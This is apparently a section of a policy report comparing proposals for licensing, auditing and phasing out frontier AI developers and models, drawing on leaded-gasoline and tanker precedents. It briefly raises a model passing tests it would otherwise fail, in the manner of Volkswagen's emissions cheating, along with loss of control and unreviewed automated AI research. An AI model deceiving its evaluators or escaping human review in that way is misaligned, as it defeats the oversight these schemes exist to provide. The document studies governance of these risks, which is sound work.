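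Training takes several months. The developer tests the model along the way and compares the results with its forecast. If the model unexpectedly matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, and looks likely to improve much more, the board can order a pause. A developer that had predicted the same leap and prepared for it could carry on, so the rule doesn't limit the pace of development.

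Meanwhile, the two sides agree on what requirements the finished model must meet and which tests will show that it does. Aviation rules are very exact. A twin-engine airplane, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. AI has little that is comparable. *Certified Safe* describes writing a complete list of requirements, and designing tests that actually show a model meets each one, as among the scheme's biggest unsolved problems.

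After training, the developer runs the tests and submits the evidence. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which. It also has to make sure the model it examines is the one customers will get. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and gave regulators false explanations until an employee told them the truth in August 2015.

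If the model meets every requirement, the developer receives a license that lists where and how it may deploy the model and any monitoring and security it must maintain. All other deployment is illegal. If the model fails, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release. Inspections and incident reports continue after launch, and the agency can suspend or revoke the license.

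This last gate mostly changes the condition in which a model arrives, not how quickly it arrives. If every model needs the same two months of tests, a lab that starts them a month before its rival also finishes a month before. The lab loses only the option of skipping the tests. It keeps its lead, and the commercial prize that drives the contest in Gan's model remains.

A release license can discourage a lab from rushing if rushing makes it more likely to fail the required tests. Suppose rushing would save a lab one month but raise its chance of failing from 10% to 40%, and a failure would delay release by four months. The added risk means an average delay of 1.2 months, more than rushing saves, so the lab does better to take its time. If the tests are poor and the chance of failing rises only to 25%, the average delay is 0.6 months and rushing saves time overall. The license therefore discourages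 rushing only to the extent that the tests catch the mistakes rushing causes.

Review times matter too. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, and *Certified Safe* estimates that no AI developer's lead lasts more than a year. If the agency took four months to review one company's model and eight to review another's, it could unintentionally decide who wins the race.

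A developer needs a way to appeal the agency's decisions. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests expedited court review and a duty to hold all equally capable models to the same standard. Another of its options would require the agency to sue before imposing any penalty. In an emergency the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Court review must be quick because rivals keep selling while a case is pending, and a developer may gain nothing from a win that takes a year.

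### Two proposals from the companies

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans for federal legislation. Both companies support published safety plans, outside assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, among other measures, but they disagree on whether the government should be able to stop a model.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, would conduct the evaluation and could recommend changes, but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release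 the model without penalty.

This is much weaker than the agency that Altman requested in 2023, but it would have some effect. Every covered lab would have to wait for the evaluation or the deadline, so none could gain customers by launching untested, and a safety team that wanted another month might get part of it. If the results were bad, the lab would still have to choose between fixing the model and releasing it as it is, with a rival close behind, as it does today. Publishing the findings would embarrass a lab that released a dangerous model, but that may not matter much to the lab compared with leading the market. And if CAISI were too underfunded to finish its evaluations before the deadline, the requirement would only delay releases briefly.

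In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants the government to be able to have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards. He had earlier backed disclosure rules, as the most that seemed possible while the form of the dangers was still unclear. Anthropic, in a summary with the same title, describes the power to block or reverse releases as going beyond current law and the bills before Congress.

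The framework itself is more tentative. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. It sets out a range of options for enforcement and would let lawmakers start with a light version. In the main option, the agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
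- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To guard against abuse, the proposed framework would not let the agency act on its own opinion of the risk.

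So even Anthropic's proposal is not quite a license, because a developer may go ahead without approval unless the government objects on a specific ground. That protects companies from arbitrary officials, but a fast-moving lab could have a model on the market before anyone has established that it is dangerous. The plan would still change the second decision in the OpenAI case, because a lab with bad results would know that a rival with equally bad results could not count on keeping its model on sale.

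Neither proposal requires a lab to get permission before training a model. Both companies want outsiders to look at automated AI research and at models in internal use, but a lab that disclosed everything could still develop models as fast as it liked until release.

### The laws that exist

American states have gone furthest with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which starts at the same time, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

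Amodei accurately groups all three as transparency laws. Each allows penalties for companies that fail to report, but none requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. OpenAI wants Congress to build on them and then override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept such an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it launches a model.

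| | Permission to train | Permission to release | Power over a model already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposal | No | No, but the developer must wait for an evaluation or a deadline | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | No | No, but a violation can block further releases | Yes, in extreme cases |
| *Certified Safe* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

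A power to recall models gives a developer some reason to be careful, since it could lose a product it has already paid to build and launch. But a lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers has nothing on sale to recall, and it can carry on building the next one.

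## Who writes the standards and who checks compliance

A safety team that wants another month of testing has a stronger case if its managers believe a rival lab must run the same tests. The managers are unlikely to believe this if the rival can choose easy tests, or if the people checking the results depend on the rival for their income. Proposals for the United States give the job of writing standards and checking compliance to a government agency, an industry body under government supervision, or private verifiers that compete for developers' business.

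### A government agency

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, leaves most of the work of writing standards and checking compliance to federal officials. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

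Each company writes and publishes its own safety framework, which must cover five dangers: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research, and loss of control. For each danger, the company states how it tests its models, what results would require it to add safeguards, and when it would notify the government. The agency sets the minimum that every framework must meet and revises it on a fixed schedule. Revisions can raise the required level of safety but never lower it.

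A company with a good safety method therefore has a reason to show it to the agency, because its rivals may then have to adopt it too. But if the company finds the method slow or expensive, it also has a reason to keep quiet, since the agency may make the method a requirement and never remove it.

Government examiners check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates this with an invented company, Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works there permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks, and Unicorn can't refuse them. The examiners see internal test results and records of who raised which concerns, but they don't approve research plans or products. Because they are there every day, they would notice if a test that used to take six weeks took two.

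In the story, Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before its own staff start using a new model. A separate government team of specialists then has 30 days to test it. They get a version without the usual safeguards so they can see what the model can do, including what it would normally refuse to do. They get further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own testers did, far enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's framework. The lead examiner sends Unicorn a letter, and the company has seven days to submit a plan. Internal use stops while it fixes the problem. If the specialists had found nothing in their 30 days, Unicorn could have gone ahead.

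Barring a lab from using its finished model to build the next one while it waits for approval deals with a weakness of release licenses. But no one needs permission to train, so labs would still gain by starting their next training run early. Rivals also wouldn't hear about Unicorn's setback, because the dispute stays confidential, although the company has to publish test results when it releases a model to the public. A lab willing to hold back only if its rivals did would have to trust that officials were being equally strict with everyone.

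The companies also report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, with figures that examiners can audit, such as the share of computing used for autonomous AI work and the share of the results that a person reviews. They must report any major change within four business days. These reports could warn the government about recursive self-improvement earlier than tests of finished models would.

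Only the government can punish a company under this plan. In an emergency, the government can also halt training or use of a model, but the order lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it. The plan expires after nine years unless Congress renews it.

At first the agency would do all the checking, because there is no healthy market in private verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the government can maintain the expertise but probably can't handle the volume of work as more companies and models qualify. Private verifiers accredited by the regulator could then help check whether companies follow their frameworks. Initially, a verifier chosen by the company would work alongside government examiners. In a mature market, two verifiers would examine each danger, one chosen by the company and the other by the government. Companies would pay them through a fund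 run by the agency, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company. The government would still do some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a framework was good enough.

All this depends on hiring. In the story, government specialists find something that Unicorn's own staff missed. An agency recruiting from the same small pool of experts as the labs may struggle to do that regularly. The plan calls for dedicated funding and special authority over pay, which would help, but the agency would still be competing with companies that offer valuable shares.

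### An industry body under supervision

The industry could also supply the experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how this idea gained support in July 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States. That requirement would be close to a release license.

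Thomas describes how such a body might work. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier lab to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that included every major lab except xAI in April 2026. Each lab would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, whom the agency would have to approve. Researchers on loan from the labs would help write the audit rules.

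The Forum would propose a rule, the public would comment, and the agency would decide within months. Minor changes, such as a new version of a test, could take effect at once, and the agency could suspend them later. FINRA already works this way, and its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has 60 days to reverse a minor change. The Forum could audit labs itself or use outside auditors. If a lab broke the rules, the Forum could suspend the model, fine the lab, or in extreme cases bar it from operating. The agency would have the final say, and might also be able to sue a lab if the Forum did nothing.

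Fees from the labs would fund the Forum, as brokers' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, so it could offer market salaries. It would also learn about new methods sooner than an outside agency, because the people who invented them would help write the rules.

But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and the AI body would have about a dozen. No single broker matters much to FINRA, whereas OpenAI would sit on the board of a body that could suspend Anthropic's newest model. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power and wants strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. On the other hand, a supervisor can watch a dozen companies much more closely than 3,000.

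The evidence is also more sensitive than a broker's accounts. A body with early access to every lab's models would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the body could become an extension of the intelligence agencies without the usual protections. If it avoided examining sensitive capabilities to prevent this, the country might first learn about them from an adversary.

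The article also proposes that nobody who defines "safe" or "tested" should take money from AI companies, which would pay for shared testing equipment instead. This would weaken the labs' influence over the standards, but it would give up part of what attracts Thomas to the model, because someone else would have to pay the standard-writers enough to keep them.

### Competing verifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single regulator. In Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer chooses one of these bodies, which audits the developer once a year. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It can still be sued if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its own use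 of a model causes the harm.

The government licenses the verifiers in this scheme, and developers need no license. A developer that doesn't join can still release models, but without the legal protection, which may be a serious loss for a company that expects many lawsuits. A lab that values a two-month lead more than the protection will stay out, and its rivals can't count on it to wait.

Developers compare verifiers partly on cost, so there is also a risk that they will all choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a negligent verifier's license, and every company that verifier certified then loses its protection. A careful lab would therefore avoid a verifier that attracts careless ones. Thomas points out that this pressure is weak if a verifier has only a few clients, and Ball wants to allow specialized verifiers that might have very few. The threat may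 also fail if most of the frontier labs use the same verifier, because the commission would have to expose all of them to lawsuits over one lab's failure and might well decide not to.

Ball wants verifiers to compete because nobody yet knows the best way to check advanced AI, and several bodies can try different methods, including automated ones. That is a good argument for varied testing, but it is less helpful in a race, where labs need to know that their rivals face the same requirements. As a compromise, verifiers could compete on how they test while the government sets one standard for what a model must pass, although Ball would not give the commission broad power to make rules.

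| | Government agency | Industry body | Competing verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | The agency sets minimums, and each developer writes a framework that meets them | The industry body, with the agency's approval | Each verifier |
| Who pays | Dedicated funding for the agency; developers pay private verifiers through an agency fund | Developers, through fees | Probably developers |
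| Who picks the auditor | The government at first; later the developer picks one and the government another | The industry body | The developer |
| Who sees the evidence | The agency, and verifiers where it uses them | The industry body and the agency | The verifier, and the commission if it investigates |
| Who can punish | The agency | The industry body, with the agency having the final say | The verifier can end a developer's legal protection; the commission can end a verifier's license |

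### The auditors that exist now

None of these arrangements is in force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest to a national scheme. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

The accord calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls. They promised to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external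 auditor*.

Under the accord, each company writes its own standards and hires the auditor who will check them. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the audits, and Gan observes that it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Two rivals could therefore keep every promise and still know very little about each other's safety.

Some labs have gone further than the accord. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works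 within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These embedded evaluators are already at work and are much like the examiners at Unicorn. The main difference is that the labs agreed to them, while Unicorn had no choice. A delay before publication could also affect the race by giving a cheating lab more time before its rivals find out.

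### What audits do to the race

To test what would happen if the auditors succeeded in getting every lab to spend more on safety, Gan raises all three labs' safety share above the usual 5% of computing power and lets them choose again how much to spend on capability research.

| Safety share of compute | Research share when labs race | Probability of catastrophe when labs race | Probability under a common rule |
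|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points. Part of the benefit disappears because the labs speed up. Safety knowledge builds up faster, so another month of waiting removes less danger, and a racing lab is less willing to wait. When the labs give 25% of their computing power to safety, they put all the rest into research and leave none for customers.

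If the labs had kept their research share at 50%, Gan's equations would give a probability of about 46% instead of 53.6%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining danger comes from how fast the labs were already going. Real labs need revenue from customers, so they could hardly speed up as much as the model allows.

Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' original pace, but only to 66% once they adjusted that pace.

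These results cover audits that make a lab spend more on safety or spend more effectively, but not audits by someone with the power to stop a model. An examiner who can halt internal use, as at Unicorn, gives a lab some reason not to rush, as does a release license with good tests. The accord's auditors have no such power. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law, but even then they would include no limit on speed.

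### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside labs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it for its own benefit. Established labs could do this by writing rules that newcomers can't meet, or rules so weak that they barely constrain the labs themselves.

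Thomas thinks the threat to newcomers is small, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance adds little to that. Newcomers could also object during public comment. This is a fair answer on cost, but rules can exclude a competitor in other ways. Ball notes that developers of open models often can't monitor how people use them. A board of established companies could require such monitoring for every frontier model, and it might have a good safety reason for doing so.

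Finance provides several cautionary examples of weak rules. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the Council on Foreign Relations article identifies the same conflict of interest when labs fund their own evaluators. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, must have more public than industry board members, but critics worry that the public members acquire their own conflicts of interest. In 1994, a scandal broke over dealers who kept their profit margins wide by avoiding share-price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. The scandal led the Securities and Exchange Commission to demand more varied boards at self-regulatory bodies.

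Thomas replies that companies influence every kind of regulator, and that an industry body would replace private lobbying with a public process. But such a body would also let companies vote on the rules, which lobbyists can't do.

Stricter rules on personnel would help in any of the three arrangements. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rotating examiners and restricting moves between regulator and lab. Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards. But many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked at a frontier lab, so each restriction makes experts harder to find.

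Labs that control their regulator might not always want weak rules. On Gan's main numbers, an industry body that cared only about its members' combined profit would vote for a drastic slowdown, but it would vote to go fast if the danger were small enough. A lab that thought it was about to win could object to a slowdown at any level of risk. The supervising agency therefore needs the power to impose rules the industry body rejects, as well as to veto rules it passes.

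### When rivals agree

An industry body must also comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Work on technical standards can qualify for this more lenient treatment, but a promise to slow development looks a lot like a limit on output.

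Felstead tests this on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a dangerous result at one lab leads the others to pause similar work. The legal risk depends on why they pause:

- If each lab decides for itself, without any agreement, there is little risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails, a court might still see an agreement to limit output. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs a better defense.
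- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both labs promised to stop work whenever METR found a serious problem at either of them, they would be close to the third case. They would be taking a legal risk to do something that most people worried about the race would welcome.

Even the accord could raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm Gan cites, because its signers plan to "meet regularly to establish standards", though their commitments are about safety controls and not speed. White House approval doesn't remove the risk, since state attorneys general, private companies and individuals can all bring antitrust cases. Felstead adds that even the possibility of a case can deter labs from working together, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what is allowed. Cooperation so far has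 been modest. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public.

Congress could remove much of the antitrust risk by giving the industry body a legal basis. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate standards among thousands of fierce competitors without antitrust liability because a statute allows it. For AI, Thomas suggests rules that include minimum testing periods before release, so the body could make every lab take the extra month.

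A limit on research would be harder to leave to the members. Labs that agreed to hold back better models could also use the agreement to protect the prices of their current ones, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they were doing so. If the government sets the limit by law, the labs don't need to agree on one among themselves.

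## Phase-out rules for developers, models and practices

A phase-out rule ends permission for a developer, a model or a practice on a set date or when a set condition is met. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, losing permission to operate would matter far more than New York's penalty for a frontier developer's first violation, which is at most $1 million. Lawmakers can also set an end date for the regulator's own powers. Proposals for frontier AI usually describe who can stop what, but few include a schedule for what happens afterwards.

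### When a developer loses its license

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes one of the toughest licensing schemes. It would require separate licenses to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, to run a data center capable of more than 10^17 operations a second, and to build applications on a licensed model. A developer that built a banned capability could lose its licenses and face prosecution, and the regulator could delete its AI systems. Applicants would have to explain how they would shut down a dangerous system, but the paper sets no timetable for shutting down a company. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the government halt a developer's work or recall a model, but it also has no procedure for closing the developer.

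If a regulator revokes a license with 90 days' notice, customers have time to move to another provider. But a lab that keeps all its permissions during the notice period has little left to lose, and might spend it training the strongest model it can. It would be safer to end training and internal research on the first day, and let the lab go on serving existing customers with models that have passed their tests. If the model itself is dangerous, customers' access to it has to end immediately.

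The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, need guarding for much longer. A company without revenue may not be able to afford that, and its security staff may be among the first to leave. American nuclear plant operators must set money aside for decommissioning while their reactors are still running, and a license could similarly require AI developers to set money aside for guarding their weights. Deleting the weights would be cheaper, but investigators might need them as evidence, and nobody could be certain that every copy was gone. If the developer had already published the weights, revoking its license would not remove the copies other people hold.

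If the regulator closed a developer, most of its staff and computing power would probably go to rivals, as researchers changed jobs and data center owners found new tenants. With three labs at the frontier, closing one could leave the other two with more researchers and chips. Closure would remove a dangerous operator, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the industry and might speed up the remaining developers. ControlAI's proposal would require data centers to track their hardware and identify their customers, so the regulator could at least see where the chips went.

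### Models, practices and powers

The EU AI Act has the most detailed transition rules for models, though these mostly cover compliance, not removal. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. They don't have to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data if that isn't feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). An old model can therefore stay on the market as long as its developer meets these duties.

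The European Commission has a separate power to remove models from the market, which it has been able to use since August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal or recall as the most extreme measure available. Officials may talk to the developer first and accept binding commitments instead. The AI Act sets no notice period, and the developer keeps a withdrawn model's weights.

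For practices, the EU sets a date by which they must stop. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. In July 2026 lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and gave companies until December 2 to comply. The ban covers sale and use, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expressly lets developers keep building the underlying capability. That may be reasonable for image generators, but a ban on dangerous AI research would have to cover development too, because the harm could come before there was anything to sell.

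ControlAI would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, even below its compute thresholds, but it gives labs no timetable for stopping. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead let each new edition of the federal standards prohibit practices that the previous one allowed. If a lab and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the work would stop until they resolved it.

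The regulator's own powers have the clearest schedule. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation limits them to nine years, with periodic reviews of each function in the later years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would also examine each function before the limit is reached. Oversight could continue after that through state rules. While the scheme lasts, a lab that obeys a federal rule also satisfies any equivalent or weaker state rule, but once it ended, labs would have to meet the state rules directly.

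| What ends | Trigger | Notice and transition | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's license, under ControlAI's proposal | A banned capability | None given | No license; the regulator can delete the developer's systems |
| A model on the EU market | A breach of duties or a serious risk | Optional talks, with no fixed period | Off the market, or on sale with limits |
| A practice, such as making sexual deepfakes in the EU | A date in the law | About four months | Illegal to sell or use |
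| The regulator's powers, under Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Nine years without renewal | Reviews in the later years | No federal scheme |

The powers would expire after nine years, but the takeoff period in Gan's model lasts only 69 months, even under a common rule. If takeoff began soon after Congress passed the law, it would be over before the powers expired. The expiry date is a check on a permanent bureaucracy, but it would do little to restrain officials in the most dangerous years, when the 72-hour limit on emergency orders would restrain them more.

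### Taking lead out of gasoline

American refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane and stop engines knocking. Lead also destroys catalytic converters, so in 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded gasoline for new cars that had them. The agency planned to limit lead at refineries from 1975 but put this off until 1979. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, set out the schedule that followed:

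| Start date | Limit on lead |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded gasoline, with a looser limit in the first year for some refineries and up to 2.65 grams for the smallest |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline; refineries may trade credits |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams |
| January 1988 | 0.1 grams at every refinery, with no more credits |
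| January 1996 | Complete ban |

A refinery that used less lead than the limit could sell the difference to one that used more. During 1985 it could also bank credits for later years, when the limit would be stricter. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had forecast, and used them to exceed the limit in 1986 and 1987. Newell and Rogers estimate that banking alone saved more than $225 million. Small refineries, which had the highest costs, gained time to adapt.

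The credits also made cheating easier. About 600 businesses that blended alcohol into leaded gasoline, mainly large service stations, joined the market and filed reports full of errors with the EPA. Some refiners claimed credits for gasoline they had never made. The agency began auditing suspects, and in 1987 it issued 17 violation notices with proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

Refinery rules accounted for only about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988. Much of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. The phase-down sped up a change that was already happening, which is much easier than forcing an industry to reverse direction.

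The phase-out of leaded gasoline also survived an attempt to weaken it. In August 1981, the Reagan White House announced a review that was widely expected to relax the rules, but in October 1982 the EPA made them stricter. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, many refiners that had opposed lead rules since the 1920s now opposed the White House's effort. Newell and Rogers explain that several large refiners had already paid for the equipment to comply, and wanted to keep the rules and end the exemptions for their smaller competitors. AI labs that had spent heavily on security might defend a licensing scheme for the same reason, though critics would call this regulatory capture.

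### Retiring single-hull tankers

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its oil and the sea. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 barred such ships from American waters in stages between 1995 and 2015, generally starting with the oldest and largest, as GAO's *Maritime Industry* describes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, followed in 1992 with a rule that larger tankers ordered after July 6, 1993 must have double hulls or an approved alternative. Owners had to convert or retire existing ones at a set age of at most 30 years. According to IMO's *Tanker safety*, the change had to be gradual because there weren't enough shipyards to convert every ship at once without severely disrupting trade.

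The National Academies expected the original schedule to remove the last single-hull tankers from the international fleet by 2023. After the tanker *Erika* sank off France in December 1999, IMO members agreed to a stricter timetable ending in 2015. After the *Prestige* accident in November 2002, they moved the deadline up again, to 2010. By then, the European Union's own faster phase-out for European ports had already taken effect, in October 2003, according to Marine Link's *EU Adopts Accelerated Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tankers* (2003). An analyst quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* expected about 40% of the world's tanker fleet to leave service by 2010. Governments could still let some ships that passed an inspection sail until 2015 or until they turned 25, whichever came first.

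Under the US rule published by CustomsMobile, owners couldn't postpone a ship's exit date by adding only double sides or only a double bottom after August 1990. But US law alone didn't force ships into retirement, and the National Academies noted that some could keep trading to other countries. A developer that lost its US license might likewise try to move its model weights and staff abroad.

### Whether the precedents fit frontier AI

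Regulators could measure lead in gasoline in grams per gallon, and an inspector could see whether a ship had a second hull. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI model is safe. Some practices are easier to measure. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, would have labs report the share of autonomous research results that a person reviews. A regulator could raise the required share in steps on published dates, perhaps from 20% to 50% to 80%. Labs might meet that requirement with reviewers who approve everything, so the plan also covers whether reviewers have the time and information to judge the work.

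Tradable credits would be a poor fit for model safety. The harm from leaded gasoline depended largely on the total amount of lead in the air, so one refinery's cleaner gasoline made up for another's dirtier gasoline. But one lab's very safe model does not offset the danger from a rival's unsafe one.

Refiners and shipowners also had substitutes. Refiners could use other additives or change how they processed oil, and the EPA estimated the real cost difference between leaded and unleaded gasoline at less than two cents a gallon. Customers of a withdrawn AI model can often switch to a competitor's, so phasing out individual models is practical. AI that does AI research is harder to replace, because human researchers are slower and a lab that stopped using AI while its rivals continued would fall behind. A refinery could have stopped adding lead on its own at modest cost, but phasing out AI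 that does AI research would need a rule that applies to all labs.

Both industries had published dates, but these changed. The lead limits started four years late, and the final date for tankers was moved 13 years earlier. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and education, were due in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. The European Commission wanted the rules to start only once it had confirmed that standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and the European Parliament insisted instead on fixed dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A 16-month delay may be tolerable for hiring software, but a different developer could take the lead in frontier AI in that time.

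### The rush before a deadline

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems show how a deadline can encourage haste. If a company sells even one unit of a system before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company with an almost finished system therefore has a good reason to sell one unit before the deadline.

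A frontier license with the same exemption would make the safety team's position worse. Suppose licensing starts on July 1 and a lab finishes training a model on June 10. Another month of testing would delay the release past July 1 and subject the model to the full licensing process, which a June launch would avoid. The lab would have a reason to skip the testing even if it had no rivals.

American tanker law largely avoided a rush of orders under the old rules by using a cut-off date that had already passed. According to UK P&I Club, a ship insurer, the cut-off for building contracts was June 30, 1990, seven weeks before the act became law. An AI law could exempt only models released before lawmakers announced the rule, and could cover training runs already in progress so that labs gained nothing by starting one early. Exemptions can also expire, as the EU's exemption for older general-purpose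 models does in August 2027.

Banking in the lead program went further by giving refiners a reason to comply early. A regulator could similarly offer a faster license review to labs that adopted its standards early. Labs care so much about being a few weeks ahead that they might value this more than money, though the review would have to remain thorough.

### Revoking a trillion-dollar license

If Anthropic's managers thought that breaking a rule carried a 1% chance of destroying their $1.75 trillion company, the expected loss to shareholders would be $17.5 billion, thousands of times New York's fine. Even an unlikely threat can make developers follow a standard, but only if managers believe it could happen.

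Regulators might be reluctant to revoke Anthropic's license. Revocation would hurt its customers, employees and shareholders, as well as suppliers counting on its spending commitments. Government agencies might lose tools they depend on, and officials would worry about closing an American lab while Chinese labs kept operating. A lab that expects this reluctance has another reason to grow quickly, since every large customer makes it harder to close.

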